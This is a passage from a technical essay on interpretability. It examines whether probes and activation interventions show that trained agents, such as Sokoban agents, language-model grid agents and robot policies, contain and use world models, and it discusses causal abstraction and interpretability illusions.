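Suppose the robot passes the copying test for the two kinds of building by switching its bets as predicted. If a search procedure chose which activations to copy by looking for ones that produce this switch, the success may be due more to the search than to the robot. The edit may also have changed the bets through a pathway the robot doesn't use in its ordinary decisions. If the robot doesn't switch its bets, it may have a second copy of the same fact elsewhere, or the edit may have been too weak to change anything.

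### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction, the formal match between a network and a simpler algorithm, doesn't specify how to translate activations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation that does this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible translation, which they call an alignment map. To copy a variable from the source run to the base run, the researcher applies the map to the activations of both, copies one part of the result across, and reverses the map to get activations from which the network can continue.

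They prove that with no limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm for the same task perfectly in interchange tests, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- No layer has the same activations for two different inputs.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
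- The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

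The proof in effect turns the map into a lookup table. The robot whose goal is either to reverse the door's position or to leave it alone has four possible inputs. The map can give each input a code number and write it in two places, as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The researcher declares that the first place holds the state of the door. Copying it from run 3 into run 1 gives (3, 1), a pair that no ordinary run produces, so the researcher can choose which activations the map turns it back into. The researcher works out what the algorithm would do with the door from run 3 and the goal from run 1, and picks activations that make the robot do that. Doing the same for all 12 mixed pairs gives an interchange accuracy of 16/16. The construction still works with infinitely many inputs, because there are more real numbers than inputs.

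None of this depends on how the robot makes its decisions. A network that had memorised an answer for every history would match an algorithm that estimates how often pushing works and then plans with the estimate. A perfect score with unrestricted maps therefore doesn't show whether the network is a lookup table or a planner.

### Learning such maps in practice

A map can exist and still be too complicated to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used Geiger and colleagues' task, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects match. For algorithms that test a pair for equality, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer when the map was a reversible neural network. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

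For one algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. The reversible network could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1,280,000 it didn't get above 55% even on its training data. The map that the theorem guarantees was apparently too complex for the network to learn.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, which started to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear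 maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

When the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the map's training data, the map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. So for the robot, a researcher should test a map in new hallways and with new goals. New examples of a familiar kind are not enough, since the map for the untrained pair-matching network scored over 80% on inputs it had not seen.

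### What a linear map assumes

Restricting the map to rotations blocks the lookup-table construction, because the same rotation must apply to all activations. In an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps identified the right algorithm. The network received three pairs of objects and had to output yes if the second pair matched and at least one of the other two did. Two algorithms for this task always give the same outputs. One checks whether the first and second pairs both match, checks whether the second and third both match, and outputs yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches, checks whether the first or third does, and outputs yes if both checks succeed.

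The researchers trained each network to use one of the two algorithms. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored almost perfectly from the second layer on. The other algorithm scored only about 0.75 or 0.65 in the second layer, depending on which algorithm the network had learned. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished. But the training had forced each variable into its own fixed group of activations, so the networks met the linear assumption by construction. The experiment doesn't show that networks meet it without being trained to.

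A linear test can reject a correct hypothesis if the network stores the information nonlinearly. Suppose a single activation records both the door and the goal. It is positive if the door is open and negative if the door is shut, and its size is 1 if the goal is to reverse the door and 2 if the goal is to leave it alone. Copying this activation transfers the goal along with the door, so the robot repeats its action from the source run, and only 8 of the 16 pairs match the prediction. A nonlinear map that separates sign from size could copy the sign alone and match all 16. Accepting the hypothesis would then be correct, since the robot does act on the sign.

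Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, powerful maps find variables that it doesn't use, and there is no accepted principle for how much complexity to allow. The debate about probe capacity also ended without one. When an intervention succeeds with a linear map, it supports the joint claim that the network uses the variable and stores it linearly. A failure counts against that joint claim but doesn't show which part is false. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the features are linear.

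### Edits that open an idle pathway

Even a linear edit can put a network into a state that never occurs in ordinary runs. In the earlier example with two stored bits, the door is open exactly when a and b differ, and the next layer depends only on a − b. Suppose we copy that difference from a run with bits (1, 0) into a run with bits (0, 0) and leave the sum unchanged. The result is (½, −½). Neither bit ever has these values in ordinary runs, but the robot still responds correctly and for the right reason. Unusual activations are therefore not a fault in themselves, but they become a problem when the edit works through a route that carries nothing in ordinary runs.

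Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. In the robot's case, x is +1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut.

| Activation | Value in ordinary runs | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

Without any edit, h₂ is always zero, so the output, 2h₂ + h₃, equals x. If we copy the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run with the door open into a run with the door shut, and leave the difference h₁ − h₂ and the third activation as they were, we get h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = −1. The output is then 2 − 1 = +1, and the robot acts as if the door were open. This doesn't show that the robot uses h₁ + h₂ to detect the door, because the edit converts a difference in h₁, which varies with the door but has no effect on the output, into a change in h₂, which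 can affect the output but never varies without the edit.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report it in GPT-2, on the same kind of sentence about two names. Alignment search found a direction inside one layer that seemed to record the positions of the names, although an earlier analysis of the model had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method altogether. Elsewhere in the same model, they found a direction that did carry the information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

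In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the developers of alignment search object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues count a direction as illusory if copying only the part that later weights use has a much smaller effect than copying the whole direction. Wu and colleagues apply this criterion to h₃, the activation that obviously determines the output. Copying h₃ from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying only the part that the criterion retains changes the output to 1.8, so the criterion rejects h₃ even though it is the correct answer. Wu and colleagues argue that most genuine representations will overlap with directions that later layers ignore, because activations normally vary in those directions.

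Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues report the illusion, the interchange accuracy was between 0.0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues relied on how far the edit shifted the model's preference between the two names, rather than on accuracy.

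These are good objections to the criterion and to the GPT-2 result, but they don't solve the problem in the small network, and neither does a removal test. Setting h₁ + h₂ to zero and leaving the difference unchanged gives h₁ = x/2 and h₂ = −x/2, and the output drops to zero. The h₁ + h₂ direction therefore passes both tests, even though in every ordinary run the sum contributes x to the output and the difference contributes −x, so the two cancel. Wu and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways.

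The cancellation is what matters for determining what the robot uses, and the researcher can easily detect it by copying h₁ and h₂ together, which leaves the output unchanged. When one direction within a group of activations has a strong effect but the whole group has none, the robot's ordinary decisions probably don't depend on that group.

### Copies that hide real use

The opposite error is to conclude from an unsuccessful edit that the robot doesn't use the information. Suppose the robot keeps the door's state in three activations, each +1 for open and −1 for shut, and acts on the sign of their sum. With the door open, the sum is 3. Erasing one copy lowers it to 2 and reversing one lowers it to 1, so the action stays the same. A researcher who tested each activation separately would find no effect, although every decision depends on the door. To change the action by reversing copies,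 the researcher has to reverse at least two in the same run.

Backup components cause a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that copying whole components in large language models can miss real causes, because later components that are normally idle compensate for the edit. The robot might normally rely on its memory of the door giving way, and listen for a draught only when that memory is missing. Erasing the memory would then leave its performance unchanged, even though the memory had guided all its ordinary decisions. If the researcher also holds the later components at their values from the unedited run, the backup can't compensate and performance should drop.

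Testing every combination of copies soon becomes impractical, because 20 possible locations give more than a million sets to try. Erasing many copies at once is also likely to damage the network in other ways.

When the right bet depends on the past, Nayebi's memory theorem shows that a robot that bets well needs the information, so if an attempt to remove it has no effect, that is evidence only about where the information is. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a robot that can look at the door again or one that always pushes, so the lack of an effect may mean that the robot doesn't use the information.

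### When the test fails as an instrument

An edit that changes nothing is informative only if the same kind of edit can change something. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) included a check of this, and the check failed. The study examined language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a probe can read the final answer partway through the reasoning, researchers sometimes take this as evidence that the model has already decided. Han and colleagues suspected that such a probe might detect only which option the model is about to mention.

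They trained one probe to identify the option about to appear and another to identify the final answer, both at the positions just before the model Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option in a synthetic reasoning task. The first probe reached 96.6% accuracy against a baseline of 23.4%, while the second reached only 22.1% against a baseline of 18.6%. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming option, so the result doesn't hold for written reasoning in general.

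To find out what the model used, Han and colleagues steered its activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another option. As a check specified in advance, they applied the edit at the point where the model writes its answer, where a working edit should be able to change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers. The edit did reach the network, since at the earlier positions it altered the next word in 20 of 400 cases. But because the check failed, Han and colleagues labelled the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

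That was the right decision. The edit could not change the answer even when applied as the model wrote it, so its failure to change the answer when applied during the reasoning is not evidence that the model had not yet decided or that the probe had found something irrelevant. Without the check, the result could easily have been misread in either way.

Han and colleagues then tried a cruder edit, replacing the entire layer-20 state before one mention with the state from before a mention of another option. The model then named that other option in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Noise of the same size had almost no effect. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any edit. They point out that the success is close to what one would expect anyway, because the complete state just before a word must contain whatever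 the later layers need to produce it. They also do not conclude that the final answer is independent of the replaced state, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

A researcher could run a similar check on the robot by editing the signal from a switch on the door frame, or the last layer before the action. If the robot's goal is to reverse the door's state and it still pushes after the researcher edits the signal to "open", the editing method needs to be fixed before anyone uses it on the memory.

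### Whether the test is circular

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection in a footnote. Researchers who edit an agent's supposed world model expect the agent to adapt its behaviour to the edit. Richens and colleagues say this assumes that the agent has bounded regret under interventions. But Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have a causal model. Anyone who uses consistent behaviour after an edit to show that an agent has a world model would then risk assuming the conclusion.

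The best reply is that the researcher predicts the consistency and then measures it. The prediction can fail, as it did when Bhardwaj and colleagues edited task progress in π0.5. It succeeded in Othello, although the experiment's design did not guarantee that. A hypothesis gains support when a risky prediction comes true, even if the hypothesis implies that prediction.

Richens and colleagues have to assume consistency when they recover the agent's own model instead of the true dynamics, because their algorithm uses only the agent's choices and includes no edit that could contradict that assumption.

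The reply is strongest when the researcher compares the edited robot with the same robot in the real situation. The researcher then predicts that the edited robot will act as it does when the door is really open, whether or not that is a good way to act. A clumsy robot that always drops its cup at the sight of an open door should also drop it after the edit. The researcher doesn't need to assume anything about regret. But researchers can make this comparison only for situations that can occur. For the Othello boards that no legal game could produce, they had no ordinary run to compare with, so they had to judge the network's moves by the rules. A failure on those boards could have meant that the network didn't use its representation of the board, or that it used the representation but applied the rules badly. The charge of Richens and colleagues keeps some force here, because anyone who took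 the failure as evidence that the network didn't use its representation would be assuming that it was competent in situations where nobody had observed its competence.

Consistency under a few edits is also much weaker than the premise of the 2024 theorem, which covers a very large set of changes to the environment itself. The robot made only of a door-frame switch wired to a motor has no model of what pushing does. Yet if a researcher reverses the signal in the wire, the robot pulls instead of pushing, as predicted. The researcher could make that prediction without assuming the robot has a causal model, and so can't infer one from the prediction's success.

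The reply fails when the researcher chooses the edit to fit the prediction. Alignment search adjusts the map until the network behaves as the hypothesis predicts, so the search itself partly produces the consistency on the training examples. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect consistency this way on the untrained language model, and only the new names revealed that it came from the map. The reply also fails if the researcher can blame every negative result on a hidden copy, a nonlinear code or a faulty edit, because then no result can count against the prediction in practice. The check that Han and colleagues specified in advance limits such excuses. If their edit had changed the answers at the point of writing, they could no longer have explained a null result earlier in the reasoning by saying that the edit was generally unable to change answers.

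## What probes and interventions have found in trained agents

Researchers sometimes know in advance that a network contains a model of its environment's dynamics. They can probe such a network as a positive control, to see what a probe finds when a model is present. The results help them interpret probes of agents whose internals are unknown.

### Simulators that contain the dynamics by construction

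IRIS and DIAMOND, the Atari simulators, predict each frame from earlier frames and the player's action, so both approximate the game's transition function. IRIS compresses each image into a few discrete symbols and uses a transformer to predict the symbols of later frames (*Diffusion for World Modeling*, 2024). DIAMOND generates each new frame by removing noise from an image step by step.

Zhang ran 10,000 frames of Breakout and 10,000 of Pong through both simulators and took the true positions of the ball and paddles from the console's memory. For Breakout, linear probes reached these R² scores in the best layer:

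| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| A network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5 on all three variables. In Pong, which has no bricks, both simulators reached at least 0.95 for the ball.

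The random network may be too weak a baseline, because its score is negative even for the paddle, which a linear probe can read from the pixels. Other untrained networks often do much better. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), probes on an untrained network had F1 scores of 0.34 on Asteroids and 0.43 on Berzerk, compared with 0.36 and 0.45 for a trained autoencoder.

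The probes found the state of the game, but their scores provide almost no information about the dynamics. In IRIS, the transformer predicts how the game will continue, while the image compressor handles one frame at a time and has no dynamics. Yet, as noted earlier, the ball's horizontal position is nearly as decodable from the compressed image as from the transformer, so a researcher with only those two scores could not tell which component contained the transition function. The scores don't separate the two simulators either, although *Diffusion for World Modeling* reports that DIAMOND's imagined games are generally more faithful to the real ones. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss what the transformer encodes about time.

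Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS's fifth layer along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations. But larger shifts in almost any direction would change the predictions more, and Zhang did not test random directions for comparison. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the position set by the edit. The Othello experiments did check whether the predictions changed in the right way.

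The three readings of the structural prediction concern agents, so they don't apply to a simulator, which chooses no actions. If an engineer connected IRIS to a planner that queried it, the combined system would have a separable model component by design. But these probes could not have identified which component contained the dynamics.

### Decoded plans in a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence that an agent uses what a probe decodes comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward alone, without a simulator or training to predict the next state. It still solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

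The agent sees the whole 8 × 8 board. Its network has three recurrent layers, which run three rounds of computation before every move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for every square.

Bush and colleagues probed each square for the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". They took the labels from the rest of the episode. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by F1, averaged over the five possible answers. Their baseline was the same type of probe applied to the raw contents of the board.

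| What the probe predicts | Activations, one square | Board, one square | Activations, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push (layer 2) | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Direction of the agent's next entry (layer 3) | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the input improved the baseline much more than it improved the probes on activations, which gained little. The network had therefore already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the relevant square. Most of this ability appeared early in training, along with the ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

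The decoded arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes develop while the network computes, growing forwards from the boxes in some examples and backwards from the targets in others. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions better. The agent found another route when the researchers added a wall across its planned one, but it sometimes kept to the old plan when they opened a shortcut by removing a wall.

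Specially built puzzles tested whether the agent uses the extra time to search. In each puzzle, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. The agent could solve at least half of the puzzles with two-square corridors without waiting, but it had to wait three steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. A search that works backward from the end of the corridor would also take longer in longer corridors.

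The method can also count against a hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each upcoming step. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles where the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, it takes the short one. They then edited the activations g of chosen squares:

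g′ = g + w,

where w is the probe's weight vector for one answer. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
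| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is a demanding test because the agent has to carry out a whole different plan competently. Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it, but that can't explain the much higher success rates of the probe vectors. After successful edits, the decoded plan also showed the long route.

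The researchers could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 puzzles with blocked corridors, the agent failed every time unless it had extra time to compute. Adding the right direction vectors let it solve puzzles of this kind without the extra time. Damage to the network would be very unlikely to have that effect.

The agent's decisions therefore depend on the decoded information. But that information is a plan, and like the predictions decoded from OpenVLA, it covers only the consequences of actions the agent intends to take. Bush and colleagues say the representations play the role of an "implicit" world model.

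These results bear more on the separable model component than on the other two readings, because they reveal something a planning process uses. They don't test the theorem about policy-encoded models, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and is competent at many different goals. Irreversible pushes rule out the first condition within a puzzle, and this agent has only one goal. The theorem about memory doesn't require the agent to store a plan, because the whole board is always visible.

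### Where the rules of movement are stored

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the rules themselves by reverse-engineering a separately trained Sokoban agent with the same type of network. The network has 96 channels, each holding one activation for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the activations directly mark planned movements. For example, if a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

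The researchers tested these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channel from the current view of the board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels erased.

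They then compared edits to the channels with edits along the directions of earlier probes, counting how often an edit made the agent take a different, specified action. For box movements, channel edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases and probe edits in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%, both low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore identify a representation the agent uses and still be a poor guide to which activations to edit.

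Because the plan is easy to read, the researchers could study the weights that build it. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every square. When the "right" channel is active at a box's square, one kernel activates the same channel one square to the right, where the push would take the box. The next round extends the route by another square. Other kernels work backwards from the targets or let a route turn a corner. Walls produce negative activations that stop a route. The same kernels carry these activations back along the route until it disappears and another can replace it.

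These kernels encode part of the transition function, the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right unless something is in the way. The rule is the same in every puzzle, so a probe trained to predict it from activations could ignore them and give the same output every time, as with the constant 0.7 for the door. The researchers instead found the rule by reading the weights, and they tested their account by changing them. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but making the kernels 1.4 times stronger stabilised longer routes and let it solve a 40 × 40 puzzle. Four other networks from separate training runs had the same kinds of kernels.

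This is better evidence of learned dynamics than any probe score in this section, but it doesn't fit the third reading neatly. In Wentworth's account, a separate search process queries the world model. In the Sokoban network, the same operation encodes the result of a push and extends the plan, so an engineer could not remove the kernels and keep the search. The agent plans and has learned some of the rules of movement, but its model and planner share at least some weights.

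### Language models that rank moves better than they choose them

Decoded information and behaviour agree in the Sokoban agent, but Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found agents in which the two often disagree. They studied three open-weight language models in two tasks. In the first, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal across a 5 × 5 board with hidden obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has discovered so far.

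The agents played badly. Across 1,400 boards, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 12.64% of episodes, GPT-OSS-20B in 54.57% and Qwen2.5-32B in 58.14%. They often moved back and forth between the same cells, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at least once in 81.2% of its episodes.

The researchers wanted to know whether the agents had failed to evaluate their options or had failed to act on the evaluation. They defined the value of a move by the number of steps left to the goal after it, treating undiscovered cells as free. They used a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows the percentage of tested positions in which the probe's top-ranked move was correct, and the percentage in which the agent's preferred move was correct.

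| Agent | Both correct | Only the probe correct | Only the agent correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The probe was right at least 97.9% of the time, and the best agent 64.2%.

In the second task, a simulated online shop called WebShop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the final rewards. In comparisons between two products, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, while the reverse was true in 8.3% to 12.7%. This evidence is weaker than the Grid result because the values are estimates from a limited number of samples and the probe was right only about 80% of the time. The page text also predicts much of a product's value, since ranking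 products by how well their text matches the request was already a strong baseline.

### Did the probe do the ranking?

Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the values of their moves without reliably using them. But the probe may have computed some of those values itself from information about the map, even if the network had not evaluated the moves. The prompt contains the agent's position, the goal and the known obstacles, and another linear probe recovered the complete known map from the activations in 72% to 80% of cases.

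In one of the researchers' own examples, the goal is three cells directly above the agent, and the cell just above the agent is blocked. Their baseline ranks moves by the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles, so it chooses to go up, into the obstacle. The correct remaining distances are 4 steps after a move to either side and 6 after a move down. A linear probe could compute these from the distance ignoring obstacles and from which neighbouring cells are blocked, which the prompt states. The distance ignoring obstacles is 4 for all three moves, and the probe could add 2 for a move down when the cell above is blocked. It could also add a large penalty for moving into a blocked cell.

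This rule fails on other boards. If the goal is also two cells to the right, moving down adds no steps, because the agent can go around the obstacle on its way. In general, the length of the shortest route is not a linear function of the map, so a linear probe on a plain copy of the map would make some mistakes. The number of mistakes it would make on these boards has to be measured, and the baseline that ignores obstacles doesn't measure it.

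Luo and colleagues provide some further evidence that the network itself does part of the computation. They trained a probe on the activations at a single position in the prompt to decode the remaining distance from every free cell on the board. The probe was much more accurate than the baseline for cells where an obstacle forces a detour, but the only baseline was again distances that ignore obstacles.

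The most useful control would be to train the same kind of probe directly on the agent's position, the goal and the status of the 25 cells. If this probe ranked the moves correctly 98% of the time, the original probe's success on the activations would show little about the network, but if it was right only 70% of the time, the network must have made the values easier to read. Probing an untrained language model on the same prompts would show how much of the original probe's success comes from the network's structure alone.

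A control task could test for the shortcut in the example by shuffling the correct rankings among positions that have the same direction to the goal and the same blocked neighbours. A probe that relied only on those two features would do equally well on the shuffled rankings, while one that decoded the effects of more distant obstacles would do worse.

Comparing layers could also help. If the map becomes fully decodable in an early layer and the values only several layers later, the network has probably computed something in the layers between. If both become decodable in the same layer, the probe may be getting the values from the map.

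None of these controls would show whether the agent uses the values. For that, the researchers needed an intervention.

### An edit based on natural changes

Luo and colleagues first tried to steer the agents along the probe's direction. They calculated the smallest edit that would change the probe's readings by the desired amount, raising the value of the move the probe rated higher and lowering that of the agent's original choice. This had little effect on the agents' preferences in any layer. Larger edits worked in some layers, but not consistently.

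They then looked for the direction in which the activations move when the values change. For the Grid task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. Each pair gave a difference in activations, Δh, and a difference in decoded values, Δv. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the first from the second by minimising

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights small. To favour a different move, they added Bδv to the activations, where δv is the desired change in values. They call the method Natural Value Transport.

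Natural Value Transport learns this direction from examples. The direction can differ from the one a probe reads, as the earlier example of the door and the brightness of the hall showed.

In the language models, the new edits shifted the agents' preferences towards the move the probe ranked higher, most consistently in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce this pattern, nor did edits made using a scrambled version of the learned relationship.

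The edits also improved play when applied throughout an episode. On 100 test boards, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the gain may have come from another feature of the system, which replaced any proposed move into a known obstacle or off the board with the best-ranked valid move. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models, and Qwen2.5-32B gained the most, from 0.358 to 0.452.

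These results show that an edit along a direction related to value can change the agents' choices, but not that the edit changed a representation of value. Marking a cell as blocked also changes the network's information about that cell, so the learned direction may partly encode the presence of an obstacle, which would also be relevant to an agent's choice. A researcher could separate value from obstacles by choosing pairs of boards with the same change in value but different changes in obstacles.

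The study doesn't test the memory theorem, because the prompt gives the agent the map at every step, so it never has to remember one. The value of a move is also different from the transition function, although calculating it correctly requires knowing where each move leads. The study is most relevant to the question of whether agents have a separable model component. It suggests that information useful for planning can be available in a network while the part that chooses actions uses it poorly.

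### Robots that go for the familiar object

The robot policies that Jiang and colleagues studied show a similar gap with much simpler information. When the researchers changed an instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the robots usually went for the original one, although a probe could decode the new name. This also happened with real robots. The policy π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the newly named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

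The policies could handle the objects, since all four succeeded in at least 98% of simulated trials on the same set of tasks when given the original instructions. But each scene contains six objects that the user could ask for. Averaged over all six requests, π0.5 would succeed about 26% of the time and the other three policies about 17%, which is about the same rate as a robot that always fetched the same object regardless of the instruction.

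Two of the four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, had also learned to predict future camera images. When the instructions changed, they went for the new object in only 0.5% and 1.8% of the simulated trials, no better than the other two policies, so learning how a scene will change does not by itself teach a robot to act on its current goal.

The robots' training may explain this. Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with one task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone. The policies seem to use language where their training made it necessary. In the set of tasks where the object to fetch varies, replacing every object name with a random noun lowered π0.5's success only from 98.2% to 96.6%. In another set, where the tasks differ mainly in their goals, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered the four policies'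 success from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%.

The probes themselves establish very little here, because the instruction already contains the name they decode. They were almost perfect even before the researchers fine-tuned the policies for the tasks, and a probe on the raw words would presumably have done as well.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for possible reasons why the name has so little influence. By an attention-based measure, the instruction contributed 18.5% to 27.9% of the input to action generation in one simulated benchmark and about 2% to 12% in another. Fine-tuning also made the activations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. The researchers did not edit the activations to test whether either finding explains the failure. A more direct test would be to copy the activations for the instruction from a run where the robot correctly fetches the milk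 into a run where it ignores a request for milk.

The name of the requested object does not bear directly on any of the three readings, because it is part of the agent's goal and the readings concern what the agent knows about its environment.

### Why these agents do not refute the theorems

Some trained agents have activations that contain useful information but seem to make little use of it in their behaviour. This does not refute the theorems that competent agents contain world models, for two reasons.

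The first is that nobody has shown that these agents meet a competence premise. The best possible policy for the 100 Grid test boards succeeds at least 68% of the time, since the steered Qwen2.5-32B did. The unsteered Qwen2.5-7B therefore has a regret of at least 1 − 0.14/0.68, or about 0.79, on those boards. The other two models have regrets of at least 0.15 and 0.13.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues can apply even to an agent with high regret, as long as the regret is below 1 and the goals are long enough. But the same bound on regret must hold for every goal in the family. If each board counts as a separate goal, an agent that always gets stuck on a solvable board has a regret of 1 on that goal, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the agent.

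Nayebi's theorem requires only low regret on average, but the regret must be on bets about transitions, which Luo and colleagues didn't offer the agents. If Qwen2.5-7B had the same regret of 0.79 on such bets, the bound on the average error, with γ = 0.25 as before, would be more than 1. The bound would then guarantee nothing, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The robots are better at their familiar tasks, but those tasks hardly test whether a policy can pursue different goals in the same scene. When the researchers tested this, the robots failed on most of the goals.

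The other reason is that the theorems show that if an agent is competent, its choices or memory contain certain information. They don't imply that an agent with decodable information will be competent or use that information. An agent that performs badly despite containing useful information therefore doesn't refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A counterexample would have to satisfy all the theorem's assumptions and perform well on the required goals, but make choices that gave a transition function outside the error bound.

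The Grid agents may be a real example of the earlier robot, which had accurate estimates but a faulty planner. A probe can recover more from such an agent than an observer can by watching its choices. The reverse is true of the list of rules that wins every bet at the door, where an observer can recover more than a probe.

The robots and the Grid agents show that an agent may not use the information a probe can decode from it. For the Grid agents, this holds even if the probe calculated the values itself. The correct ranking would still be linearly decodable, by the definition of "linearly decodable", and the agents would still have chosen a worse move in at least a third of the positions. The Sokoban agent does use its decoded plan, but the edits were needed to show this, because agents that don't use the decoded information also have high probe scores.

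## What would confirm or refute a prediction about internal structure

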